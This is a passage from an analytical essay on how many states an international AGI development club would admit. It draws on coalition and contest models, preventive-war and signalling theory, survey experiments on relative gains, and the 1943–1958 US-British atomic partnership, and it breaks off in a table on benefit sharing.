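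If admission has to be unanimous, the club stays at five, even if the other four founders have an r of zero, because the member that cares most about rank can block any new member. Without that state, the club could grow to eight. Founders that want a large club therefore have to consider how much a potential partner cares about rank, as well as what it can contribute, before they give it a veto.

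Under majority rule, the three founders with the lowest r could begin admitting others, and the club would grow to ten as long as the newcomers didn't oppose later applicants. The founder with r = 1 might threaten to leave, but the others could safely ignore the threat, because that founder's payoff would be zero in a club of ten and −9 if it left the other nine.

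## What does a club risk by staying small?

In the calculations so far, the incumbents either had AGI already or were sure to get it, and the states they turned away could do nothing in response. Under those assumptions, a founder that cared enough about rank could do best alone. But real founders might lose the race to another group, and the states they turn away might help that group, cut off supplies or even attack. Even a founder that wants to keep its rank therefore has reasons to want partners.

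### The smallest coalition that wins

The American political scientist William Riker studied a similar problem in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). He considered contests over a fixed prize, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Once a coalition has enough members to win, an additional member would only take a share of the prize. Riker concluded that if the players know how many members they need, coalitions will shrink until they are just large enough to win. He called this the size principle.

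Suppose nine parties of equal size compete for 90 government posts, and any five can form a government. With five parties in government, each gets 18 posts. A sixth party would reduce that to 15, but if one of the five left, the remaining four would get nothing. The need to win therefore sets a minimum size for the coalition.

In a race to AGI, nobody knows how many states it takes to win. Suppose instead that a club's chance of winning rises gradually with its size. If a club of k equal states competes with a rival bloc of m states, let its chance of winning be

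k²/(k² + m²)

The winners split a fixed prize equally, so each member of the club can expect a share of k/(k² + m²), which is largest when k = m. Against a bloc of three, the figures are:

| Members | Chance of winning | Share of the prize if the club wins | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 74% | 0.20 | 0.15 |

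A state on its own would keep the whole prize but win only one time in ten. It does better with two partners, even though it must then give up two-thirds of the prize.

This result depends on the squares in the formula, which make a side twice as large four times as likely to win. If that side were only twice as likely to win, a lone state could expect a quarter of the prize against the same bloc, and adding a partner would reduce its expected share to a fifth. If the larger side always won, the best club would have four members, as Riker's principle predicts. The need to win therefore keeps a club from shrinking to one member only if combining forces improves its chances enough to make up for dividing the prize.

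*Compound Attrition Games* (Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman, 2026) models much the same trade-off between a coalition's strength and its members' shares. A member's expected payoff is its coalition's chance of winning times its own share of the prize, minus the cost of its effort. The coalition's chance of winning is proportional to its members' combined effort, and each member's share is proportional to its own part of that effort.

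Each state's expected gain is its coalition's chance of winning multiplied by the share of the prize it would then receive. If six states make equal efforts, each can expect a sixth of the prize, whether they compete as three against three or four against two. On these assumptions, a state that switches sides raises its new partners' chance of winning by just enough to offset their smaller shares.

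Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman also suggest a version for governing parties in which disagreement weakens a coalition. The coalition's strength is the sum of its members' commitments, reduced by a factor that depends on how much those commitments vary. Suppose three members each have a commitment of 1, and a fourth joins with only 0.2. The sum rises from 3 to 3.2, but if the penalty for variation has a weight of 1, the coalition's strength falls to about 2.8. A half-hearted partner can therefore weaken a club. Their data are about cryptocurrencies, gold, copper and oil competing for investors' money, so they provide little evidence about states.

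### When losing is worse than not winning

In the contest above, a losing club gets nothing. Losing would be much worse if the winner of a race to AGI could dominate everyone else. If each member of a losing club suffers a harm equal to a tenth of the prize, the best club size against a bloc of three rises from three to four. If the harm is half the prize, the best size is ten.

The risk of harm from losing makes partners more valuable, because winning protects every member fully even though they have to divide the prize. If a club of ten wins, each member gets only a tenth of the prize but avoids all of the harm.

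In the earlier ten-state example, the founder was sure to have AGI and cared about its share of power, so it wanted fewer partners as AGI became more powerful. A state that might lose the race could instead want more partners as AGI became more powerful, because a rival with AGI would be a greater threat. A founder might therefore seek many partners while the outcome is uncertain and regret having them once it is clearly ahead. Potential partners that foresee this would want guarantees before they join.

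### What excluded states can do

A state that the club turns away may join its rival. Suppose a club of three faces a bloc of three, and another state applies to the club. Admitting it would reduce each member's expected share from 0.167 to 0.16, so the members would prefer it to stay neutral. But if they refuse and it joins the rival bloc, each member's expected share falls to 0.12. They should therefore admit it if they think the chance of it joining the rival is more than one in seven. The rejected state might also help the rival without joining, for example by selling it chips.

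Excluded states could also start a project together. Suppose ten equal states compete for the prize, and a club's strength is again the square of its size. If the states outside the club all compete separately, the best club has three members, each of which can expect 0.19 of the prize. But if the other seven unite, the three members can expect only 0.05 each. When all the outsiders are sure to unite, the best club has seven members, each of which can expect 0.12. Yi's firms likewise admitted more members when the excluded firms could form a venture of their own.

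The excluded states are less of a threat if they lack computing power, distrust each other or can't agree on who would pay for a joint effort. The club might also keep them from uniting by admitting one or two of the most capable.

Other states can pressure the club without building AGI themselves. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. A government that controls a supplier like these can slow the club down by withholding exports. It has less control over researchers, who can move abroad.

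The earlier rule for admission left out what the founder could lose by refusing. Suppose an applicant would contribute 0.2 but the founder would lose 0.25 in rank by admitting it. The founder would normally refuse, to avoid a net loss of 0.05. But if the applicant could respond by withholding supplies worth 0.1 to the founder, the founder would do better to admit it. Admitting the chief rival in the earlier example would mean a net loss of 2.5, so the founder would do better to admit it only if the rival could do more than 2.5 of damage when refused.

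The founder may doubt that the supplier would carry out its threat, because withholding exports also costs the supplier money. The threat may also weaken over time, since the club can stockpile chips or build its own factories, perhaps with help from AGI. A supplier therefore has the most leverage early in the race. But if it uses that leverage, the club may see its dependence as a danger. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) note the view that trade strengthens peace only when states don't fear that their partners will cut them off.

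### Attacking before the lead is decisive

An excluded state that expects to become helpless could take the more extreme step of attacking while it still can. War destroys things that both sides want, so both would always prefer some peaceful settlement. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains that states may still fight if one side is about to become much stronger and can't commit to keeping the settlement.

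Suppose two evenly matched states share an income of 1 a year. The winner of a war would take all future income, but the war would permanently destroy 20% of it. Each state can therefore expect 0.4 a year from fighting now, so both would prefer to divide the income equally and get 0.5 each.

Suppose one of the two states will have AGI next year, which will raise its chance of winning a war to 90%. It could then expect 0.72 a year from fighting, so it would not accept less than that in any later settlement. The other state would be left with at most 0.28, so it does better by attacking now, even though both states would prefer a lasting equal division. The rising state can promise such a division, but next year it will have good reason to demand more.

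The rising state could try to make up for this by handing over this year's entire income. That would be enough only if the other state cared relatively little about the future, valuing each year's income at less than about 83% of the previous year's.

For states that care almost as much about later years as about this one, Powell's condition for war is

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, and d is the fraction of income that war would destroy. In the example, Δ is 0.4 and d is 0.2, so the left side is 0.32 and the states fight. They would stay at peace if AGI raised the chance of winning by less than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy at least half of everything, no increase would be large enough to cause it. This is one reason why nuclear weapons might prevent a war over AGI, provided that they would still work once the rising state had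 it.

A club could also prevent the war by sharing enough of its AGI with the outsider to keep Δ below the threshold. It would have no such reason to share with states too weak to attack. A club that cares about its rank most wants to exclude a strong rival, but that rival may also be the most dangerous state to refuse.

Powell shows that a first-strike advantage can lead to war in a similar way, even if neither state is otherwise rising. A state that waits gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the opponent. With evenly matched states and the same 20% loss, no peaceful division is secure if the side that attacks first has more than a 62.5% chance of winning. AGI might create such an advantage if it made surprise cyberattacks much more effective.

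### Can outsiders see what the club is doing?

Monteiro and Debs say that economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive war are exceedingly rare. Their earlier article, *Known Unknowns* (2013), points out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which states choose to make. If other states can see the investment clearly, their threat to attack deters it, and peace holds. If they can't, a state may be tempted to build up in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup.

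*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, applies this reasoning to the 2003 Iraq War. The Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme. Outsiders could make the same mistake about an AGI club. Keeping the club small and secretive would help protect its models from theft, but would also make it harder for outsiders to tell how far ahead the club was. They might then attack even if the club had no decisive lead.

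A rising state could instead reassure others by limiting its own future power. States sometimes do this by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning arms programmes to avoid war, and Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why they don't always do so. Giving up AGI would mean giving up its civilian benefits, so a club may prefer to keep AGI and show that it won't use it to dominate others.

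### Signals of restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They define powerful AI as systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. A club with a large lead would have the same difficulty reassuring its adversaries, though the paper doesn't discuss admission to a club.

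They model it as a game between a leader and a rival. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to exploit it. A restrained leader gains nothing from exploiting it.

For example, suppose that each side would lose 10 in a war now, and that the rival would lose 50 if the leader later exploited its advantage. An aggressive leader would gain 30 by exploiting it. If the leader refrains, both sides get 0. The rival will attack only if it thinks the chance of exploitation is more than 20%, because a 20% chance of losing 50 is as bad as a certain loss of 10.

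Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal, which differ in when the leader pays and whether its later behaviour affects the cost.

| Signal | Example | When it can reassure the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public pledge that would damage the leader's reputation if it broke it | If breaking the pledge costs at least 30 |
| Sunk cost | Spending money now that the leader can't recover | Never on its own |
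| Instalment cost | Committing to regular payments, whatever happens | Never on its own |
| Reducible cost | Handing over assets that the leader gets back only if it shows restraint | If the assets are worth at least 30 |

Spending money can't show that a leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader has even more reason to spend it. Both want to avoid a war now, but the aggressive leader also expects to gain 30 later. Any signal expensive enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore deter the restrained one too.

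A pledge or deposit works by making exploitation unprofitable. If an aggressive leader would gain 30 by exploiting its advantage, losing a deposit of 20 would still leave it 10 ahead, so the rival should not trust its promise. With a deposit of 30 or more, even an aggressive leader does no better by breaking its word, so the rival can believe the promise without knowing which kind of leader it faces.

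A signal can reveal the leader's type only under stricter conditions. An aggressive leader might fear that if it left its advantage unused, the rival would catch up and threaten it. If it expected to lose at least 10 in this way, it would rather fight now than give up the option of exploiting its lead. It would then refuse a pledge that carried a penalty of 40 or more for breaking it, while a restrained leader would make the pledge.

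Large enough penalties are hard to arrange. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might be too weak to punish a state with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think deposits are more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But a deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer, and the United States might be able to take the chips back by force.

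Another proposal is to make exploitation technically impossible, for example by building AI that refuses to help with it. Developers can't yet make AI refuse such requests reliably. The rival would also need to know that the leader had no secret unrestricted system, which could require intrusive checks on the leader's data centres.

If a signal works only because today's leaders are restrained, the rival has to consider the chance that they will change their minds or be replaced by aggressive ones. With the numbers above, the rival would hold back only if that chance were at most 20%.

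Reassurance is more likely to work if the rival is also unsure that a decisive advantage is possible or that the leader will get one. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 70% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the leader will get it if so, and a 70% chance that the leader would then exploit it. The overall risk is 34%, so the rival attacks. If diplomacy and other signals reduced the last of these chances to 40%, the overall risk would fall just below 20%, and the rival would hold back. Signals may therefore prevent a war even if they could never reassure a rival completely.

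Additional members might also make a club's promises more credible. Suppose a rival is certain the club will gain a decisive advantage, but the club can use its AGI against others only if every member agrees. If each member had an independent 40% chance of becoming aggressive, a lone owner would pose a 40% risk, but two members would pose only a 16% risk. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because allied governments are likely to become aggressive for the same reasons and at the same time, and one member might seize control of the system. Shared control would reassure the rival only if the rival could see that the vetoes worked. Patell and Guest leave open whether several countries acting together could find stronger ways to show restraint.

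### Small coalitions without rivalry

A coalition may also stay small for reasons unrelated to rank or the need to win. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) studies a leading state that organises others to provide a public good. The leader chooses which states to include and how much effort to demand from them. A given effort is the same burden for every member, but it produces more of the good if the member is large. Members care only about how much of the good they receive and the burden of their own effort.

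A small state's contribution makes little difference to how much of the good it receives, so if the leader demands too much effort, the state does better by free riding, even if the other members punish it by stopping work for a while. The leader can therefore either ask for less and keep the small states, or ask for more and work only with larger ones.

A more dominant leader tends to choose a narrow coalition that demands a lot of its members, while a weaker leader tends to choose a broader one that demands less. A very large leader also struggles to punish free riders, because it values its own output so much that others don't believe it would stop producing. Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of sets of states, raising the leader's size from 0.65 to 1 while keeping the total size of the other states at 2. Coalition size here means the combined size of the members other than the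 leader.

| Other states | Coalition size, from weakest to strongest leader | Effort demanded, from weakest to strongest leader |
|---|---|---|
| Many, mostly small | Falls from 0.88 to 0.64 | Rises from 1.80 to 2.86 |
| Fewer, with sizes spread evenly | Falls from 1.25 to 1.09 | Rises from 5.04 to 7.40 |

If a dominant state led a small AGI coalition, we couldn't tell from the coalition's size alone whether the leader was limiting membership to protect its rank. Smaller states might have stayed out because the coalition demanded too much of them. In that case, it could attract more members by asking for less, whereas a coalition that limits its own membership already has willing applicants.

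The trade-off depends on the assumption that every member has to make the same effort. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that a leader could get every state to take part by setting each one a separate demand. They defend the assumption by pointing out that international agreements usually set contributions by general rules.

Their result also applies only if outsiders can enjoy the good. If the leader can pay a fixed cost to exclude non-contributors, the incentive to free ride disappears and every state contributes. A dominant leader is also more likely to choose exclusion. This explanation for small coalitions therefore applies to AGI mainly where its benefits reach non-members. If an AGI club could exclude outsiders at low cost and still stayed small, the model would not explain it, and concern about rank would become a more likely cause.

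The United States was exceptionally dominant after 1945, so the model suggests it would exclude others, yet it helped build broad economic institutions. Stone and colleagues attribute this to the Soviet threat. The United States needed strong allies, so excluding them from the benefits of cooperation would have done too much damage to its own interests. The model doesn't include a rival, so this explanation comes from their reading of the history.

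## Do people and governments give up gains to stay ahead?

So far we have been free to choose r, the weight on relative gains. To measure it, a researcher would have to offer a state a choice in which staying ahead means giving up some of its own gain. Suppose the state can pick either a deal that gives it 5 and its partner 8, or one that gives it 4 and its partner 3. In a world of two states, it should pick the second deal whenever r is above 0.2. A few more choices like this would narrow r down further.

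Psychologists have run tests of this kind on groups. *How Much is One American Worth?* (Mutz and Lee, 2020) describes a classic experiment that Henri Tajfel and colleagues published in 1971. People could choose the largest possible benefit for their own group, with the other group getting just as much, or a smaller benefit that was still more than the other group got. They typically chose the smaller benefit. The groups meant almost nothing to their members and the stakes were small, so the result is weak evidence of what people would give up for rank when a lot is at stake.

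The evidence about countries is less clear-cut. It comes from surveys about trade and AI, from trade policy, and from the atomic partnership between the United States and Britain.

### Survey experiments on trade deals

*Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) comes closest to a direct test. In August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, Yeung and Quek surveyed 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Some respondents read that the United States might remove limits on Chinese imports, which would benefit both Americans and Chinese. About half of them also read that the Chinese would gain significantly more. Other respondents read that the United States might impose import limits, which would help Americans and hurt the Chinese. About half of them also read that the Chinese would lose more than Americans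 gained. Yeung and Quek repeated the experiment with an unnamed "Country X" in place of China. Respondents rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour).

| Proposal | Extra information | Partner | Support without it | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits, both countries gain | Partner gains more | China | 4.40 | 3.69 |
| Remove limits, both countries gain | Partner gains more | Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 |
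| Impose limits, only Americans gain | Partner loses more than Americans gain | China | 3.39 | 2.82 |
| Impose limits, only Americans gain | Partner loses more than Americans gain | Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 |

When both countries stood to gain, the share of Americans who supported the deal fell by about 11 percentage points if China would gain more. Roughly one respondent in nine therefore gave up a gain for Americans because China's would be larger. The effect for Country X was less than half as big and could be due to chance. Even when China would gain more, the average respondent leaned slightly in favour of the deal.

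Some of those who changed their minds may have thought the deal unfair without considering power. Fairness could lower support for an unequal deal with any country, but it doesn't easily explain why support fell more for a deal with China. Concern about China's gains was especially strong among nationalists, foreign policy hawks, and Republicans.

Respondents liked the import limits less when they hurt China more, whereas someone who cared only about rank would have liked them more. Yeung and Quek conclude that people dislike harming foreigners, even in a rival country, and that this can outweigh their concern with relative gains. They expect this reluctance to matter less when people merely turn down a deal, because that leaves foreigners no worse off. If so, voters might more readily tolerate an AGI club that refuses applicants than one that sabotages them.

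An earlier experiment found that a trading partner's gains had no effect, on average, on Americans' support for a trade policy. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, asked 2,350 Americans in December 2013 about a policy that would create American jobs. Some read that the trading partner would also gain jobs, and others that it would lose them. Average support was 2.78 in one group and 2.74 in the other, on a scale from 1 to 4. Yeung and Quek suggest that two motives may have cancelled out, since a policy that takes jobs from foreigners improves America's relative position but also harms people.

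The average also combined opposite preferences. Mutz and Kim had measured social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy over equality between groups. People who scored below the median liked the policy more when both countries gained, while those above the median preferred the partner to lose. The half of the sample who had said months earlier that trade creates jobs abroad and destroys them in the United States also preferred the partner to lose.

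Some of these people may not have cared about rank. Respondents also thought Americans would gain more when the other country lost jobs, even though the policy gave Americans the same gain either way. Someone who believes the world has a fixed number of jobs will distrust any deal that creates jobs abroad, even if their r is zero.

The experiment also included a policy under which 1,000 people abroad would gain jobs for every American who lost one, and only 22% of respondents favoured it. This shows how little weight they put on foreigners' welfare, which is different from wanting to stay ahead of other countries. A government that cared only about its own citizens' absolute gains would also reject the policy.

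Mutz and Lee add a comparison with Canada, where 2,000 people answered the same questions in May 2016. Canadians liked the policy more when both countries gained. The American half of the comparison has the same dates and sample size as the 2013 experiment, so only the Canadian half is new evidence. Mutz and Lee think the two countries differ because Americans are keener on competition, but accept that there could be another explanation. One possibility is that Canada trades mostly with a far larger neighbour that it has no prospect of overtaking, so Canadians may have less reason to think about rank. If size matters in this way, surveys of Canadians are a poor guide to how the founder of an AGI club would behave.

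### Which partner, and which kind of rivalry?

In an experiment in *Motivations for Choice* (Rousseau 2002), Americans considered a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to Russia, China, Japan or Canada. Yeung and Quek report that respondents were more likely to support an agreement with Canada or Russia than one with China or Japan. Japan was an American ally and Russia a former adversary, so respondents seem to have worried more about economic competition than about war. But every version gave the partner the larger gain, so the experiment can't separate a concern with relative gains from a dislike of dealing with a particular country.

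In an experiment published in 2001, Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro varied both the trading partner and the division of gains. Their twelve scenarios described the partner as an ally or an enemy, and as rich or poor. Support for restricting trade was highest when the United States would fall behind a rich enemy. This fits the idea that governments give each state its own weight, at least if they think like their voters.

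Rousseau also found that people often follow other rules, such as dividing gains equally, and that some switch rules depending on the situation. These people may compare themselves with others when they stand to gain, but think only about their own outcome when they stand to lose. Using a single r for each person would then be misleading, much as using a single k for each pair of states was in the earlier debate.

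### Opinion about AI

Surveys suggest that many Americans care about leading in AI, though most of the surveys don't measure what people would give up for it. In a survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025, reported in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership was more important, but they were no more worried about China. RAND infers that worry about a Chinese lead comes mostly from people's general view of China.

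When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked a similar question in June 2026, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. The two surveys used different scales, so Pew's lower figure doesn't show that interest in leadership has fallen. Pew also found that three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was. For many respondents, "leading" may therefore mean catching up, which is closer to the motive of Grieco's defensive states than to a wish for domination.

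Support for AI leadership weakens when a survey question asks people to give something up for it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey in which most American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if the country might lose its lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll with a similar result, but it was paid for by a campaign of creative organisations that wants such rules. Both polls asked voters to weigh a lead against safety, and voters might answer differently if the alternative were to share the technology with China.

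*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries. Respondents chose between hypothetical sets of AI rules whose features varied at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

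Respondents in China and the United States, the two countries with the most rank to lose, were the least enthusiastic about working with other countries. This is what we would see if they cared about their country's rank, but they may simply expect their own governments to write the rules either way. People can also favour common rules for AI without wanting to share the AI itself.

These attitudes may also be easy to shift. In an experiment described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 American survey report, most messages barely changed respondents' views. But one message led to 27% less agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. People who read it were also more likely to see such investment as incompatible with cooperation.

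### From voters to governments

A survey respondent loses nothing by rejecting a deal, but a government that does so gives up the gains. Officials also have advisers and intelligence reports, and they may think harder than most voters about what a partner could do with new technology, which could make them either more or less worried about rank.

Surveys are more useful for showing what a government could defend in public. A leader who wanted to admit China to an AGI club would face voters who already dislike deals from which China gains more. If this concern is strongest in one party, as Yeung and Quek found, a country's r could change at the next election. An applicant would then have to satisfy later governments as well as the one that admits it.

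### Fear of the larger gain in trade policy

Trade policy provides evidence of what governments did, but their motives are harder to establish. Grieco tested his argument in *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), which examines how the United States and the European Community carried out the codes of the Tokyo Round. These trade talks ended in 1979, and the codes dealt with barriers other than tariffs, such as subsidies, technical standards, and government purchasing rules that favour domestic firms.

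The case was a hard test of Grieco's argument, because the two sides were close allies with a long history of trade agreements. If cheating were the main obstacle to cooperation, the codes should have worked about equally well, since the same governments met under all of them and could punish each other for breaking the rules. Some did work well, but others ran into trouble, including the codes on government purchasing and technical standards. Grieco partly blamed European fears that American firms would gain more.

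But European governments had other reasons to resist. State-owned telephone and electricity companies bought much of their equipment from national suppliers, which stood to lose orders to American firms. A government protecting such a supplier may be avoiding an absolute loss of jobs and votes, whatever the Americans gain. The Europeans may also have been holding out for better terms, as in Fearon's account of hard bargaining. The two sides signed a wider agreement on government purchasing in 1994, which suggests that the terms mattered, though the likely balance of gains may also have changed by then.

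Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examines how the United States, which feared being overtaken, responded to Japanese industrial policy in aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Mastanduno saw "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in American policymaking (quoted in Yeung and Quek).

The aircraft was the FSX, a fighter Japan planned to develop from the American F-16 with American help. The two governments agreed on the project in 1988, but critics in Congress and some officials feared that Japan would use the technology to build a civil aircraft industry. In 1989 the new Bush administration reopened the agreement, secured about 40% of the production work for American firms, and restricted the software Japan would receive. In the satellite dispute, the American government threatened trade sanctions until Japan agreed to let foreign firms compete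 for many of its government satellite orders. But the administration opposed support for particular industries, and it largely refused when American electronics firms asked for public money to match Japan in high-definition television.

Production work and satellite orders are absolute gains, which the United States would have wanted even if it did not care about Japan's position. The restrictions on software are better evidence of a concern with rank because they earned American firms nothing directly, though they may have protected future sales. The television case shows that some officials can worry about rank without the government acting on it, in this case because of a belief in free markets.

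In *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested whether states trade more with their allies. Trade makes both partners richer, and either can spend some of the extra wealth on its army. A partner's stronger army makes a state safer if the partner is an ally and less safe if it is an adversary, so states should trade more freely with allies. Using 80 years of data on the major powers, starting in 1905, Gowa and Mansfield found that alliances increased trade substantially. The effect was stronger when two great powers dominated the world than when there were several, which fits Liberman's point that alliances are more fluid among several great powers.

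Trade could also lead to alliances, because countries that trade heavily have more reason to defend each other. And allies often have similar political systems and legal rules, which make trade easier. During the Cold War, the planned economies of the Soviet bloc would have traded relatively little with the West even without military rivalry.

### The atomic partnership, 1943–1958

Atomic energy resembles AGI more closely than trade does. It could produce both electricity, which other countries could use without making anyone worse off, and weapons, whose value depended heavily on who else had them. The United States shared the technology with its closest ally, stopped, and later resumed sharing it.

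Britain was ahead at first. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235. By July 1941 a British committee had concluded that the bomb was feasible. That October, President Roosevelt suggested that the two countries coordinate or even combine their work. The British responded coolly, partly because they doubted that the Americans could keep secrets.

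Within a year the far larger American project had overtaken Britain's, and Britain wanted the partnership it had neglected. American officials now saw less reason to agree. In January 1943 they limited the exchange to information that Britain could use during the war, because they suspected it wanted the rest for its postwar industry. Each country had been reluctant to share while it led, much like the owner of AGI in the earlier example of defensive states.

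Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation in August 1943 by signing the Quebec Agreement. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it with them. In effect, each had a veto over new members. Churchill also gave up any claim to industrial or commercial advantages beyond what the American president considered fair.

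That last promise worked like the compensation in Fearon's second condition, because it let Britain share in the weapon without gaining ground on American industry. The war also helped cooperation, because both governments feared a German bomb and British scientists could speed up the work at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat.

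American atomic cooperation with Britain did not last. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not at first find their copy of the 1944 agreement. In November, President Truman signed a statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. But in April 1946 he told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that this did not oblige the United States to help Britain build its own atomic plants. That August he signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which banned almost all sharing of atomic information with other countries, including Britain.

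The United States seems to have stopped partly to protect its rank. It had the only atomic bombs in the world, many in Congress wanted to keep it that way, and it no longer needed Britain's wartime help. But it also had two other reasons to stop.

One was secrecy. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and in March British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the project there. The other was domestic politics. Congress was mainly arguing over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, and most members had never heard of the Quebec Agreement. McMahon later said he would have treated Britain differently if he had known about it. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Truman had refused to help with the plants before the act passed.

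It is also hard to tell a concern for secrecy from a concern for rank. Suppose a founder has an r of 1, gives its chief rival 80% of the weight and an ally 5%, and owns a technology that would bring any other state a gain of 10. By the earlier rule for admission, the founder loses 0.5 from the ally's gain. If admitting the ally also creates a 10% chance that the technology leaks to the rival, the expected loss from the leak is 0.8. The founder might then turn the ally away because it cares about its rank against the rival, even though it hardly minds the ally's own gain. The United States could have refused for the same reason, with the Soviet Union as the rival.

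Britain responded by building its own bomb, a decision that a small group of ministers made in secret in January 1947. It also had bargaining power, because it and the United States had agreed to split the uranium ore they obtained from abroad, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and the United States needed more than its half. In January 1948, Britain gave up its veto over American use of the bomb and, for two years, most of its ore. In return it received information on several topics, though little of it concerned weapons. A state that controls an essential supply can therefore get concessions from those that exclude it, but Britain's ore wasn't enough to get it readmitted.

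The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly. Protecting that monopoly was no longer a reason to refuse Britain, and the two governments discussed a closer partnership. But the talks collapsed after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs early in 1950. Fuchs, a physicist, had gone to Los Alamos with the British mission and passed secrets from there to the Soviet Union. Fear of leaks explains the collapse better than fear of British power does.

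Britain tested an atomic bomb off Australia in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific in 1957. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which showed that its rockets would soon be able to reach American cities. Later that month President Eisenhower, who had long thought the McMahon Act a mistake, promised the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to ask Congress to change it. Congress amended the act in the summer of 1958, and Britain and the United States signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that July. They have shared information on nuclear weapons ever since.

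So much had changed by 1958 that the case can't isolate the effect of any one change. The Soviet threat made a capable ally more valuable, and there were fewer secrets left to protect from Moscow. Britain had also built its own bomb, so refusing to share could no longer keep it from having one. The United States had thousands of warheads and Britain a few dozen at most, so sharing designs did little to weaken the Americans' relative position.

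The new law let the United States share weapon designs only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own, and at the time only Britain qualified. An incumbent that cared about rank might well choose such a rule, because it admits states that have already caught up, over which the incumbent has little lead left to lose, and refuses those that would gain the most. The rule also had a more public-spirited purpose, since Congress didn't want to create new nuclear powers. But it rewarded allies for developing their own nuclear weapons, which exclusion was supposed to discourage. An AGI club with a similar rule would give outsiders a reason to race towards AGI to gain admission.

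### Why none of this measures a preferred club size

In the surveys, the trade cases and the atomic partnership, people and governments cared about relative gains, but how much they cared depended heavily on the partner and the circumstances. Americans were warier of China's gains than of an unnamed country's, and the major powers traded more with allies. But being an ally didn't always help, as Japan and Britain found. In most of the cases, governments also had other reasons for their choices, and nobody can tell how much they would have given up for rank alone.

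Even with a precise estimate of r, we could not tell how many members an incumbent wants, because that number also depends on which states the incumbent fears and what each newcomer would bring.

Nearly all the evidence concerns deals between two parties, so it can't show how an incumbent's attitude changes as a club grows. After 1958 the United States shared its weapon designs with one country, but only that country met the condition it had set, so this doesn't mean that it wanted a club of exactly two.

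A better test would show people several proposed AGI projects that differ in how many states belong, which states they are and what each contributes. If support rose with the first few members and then fell, even though each new member contributed at least as much as it took, that would be evidence that people prefer a small coalition. Surveying the officials who negotiate such projects would be more informative than surveying voters, though officials may be less candid.

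## Can a club grow without costing its members their standing?

In the calculations so far, a state that joined the club got everything the founders had, and an incumbent could either accept that or turn the applicant away. Real clubs have more options, such as selling medicines to a state without showing it the AI that designed them, or giving it a share of the profits without a vote. An incumbent that can offer something valuable while keeping its lead has less reason to refuse applicants.

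### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Benefit sharing gives others gains that leave the balance of power roughly unchanged, while power sharing gives them gains that shift it. A cure for malaria is clearly a benefit and a copy of the AI that found it is clearly power, but much of what an AGI club could offer lies in between.

Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things that leading states or companies could share: the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. A club could also share what its AI discovers, or a say in how the club uses it. This table runs roughly from benefit to power:

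| What the club shares | How the recipient could turn it into power | Can the club take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | A healthier population works and fights better, but the effect is slow | No |
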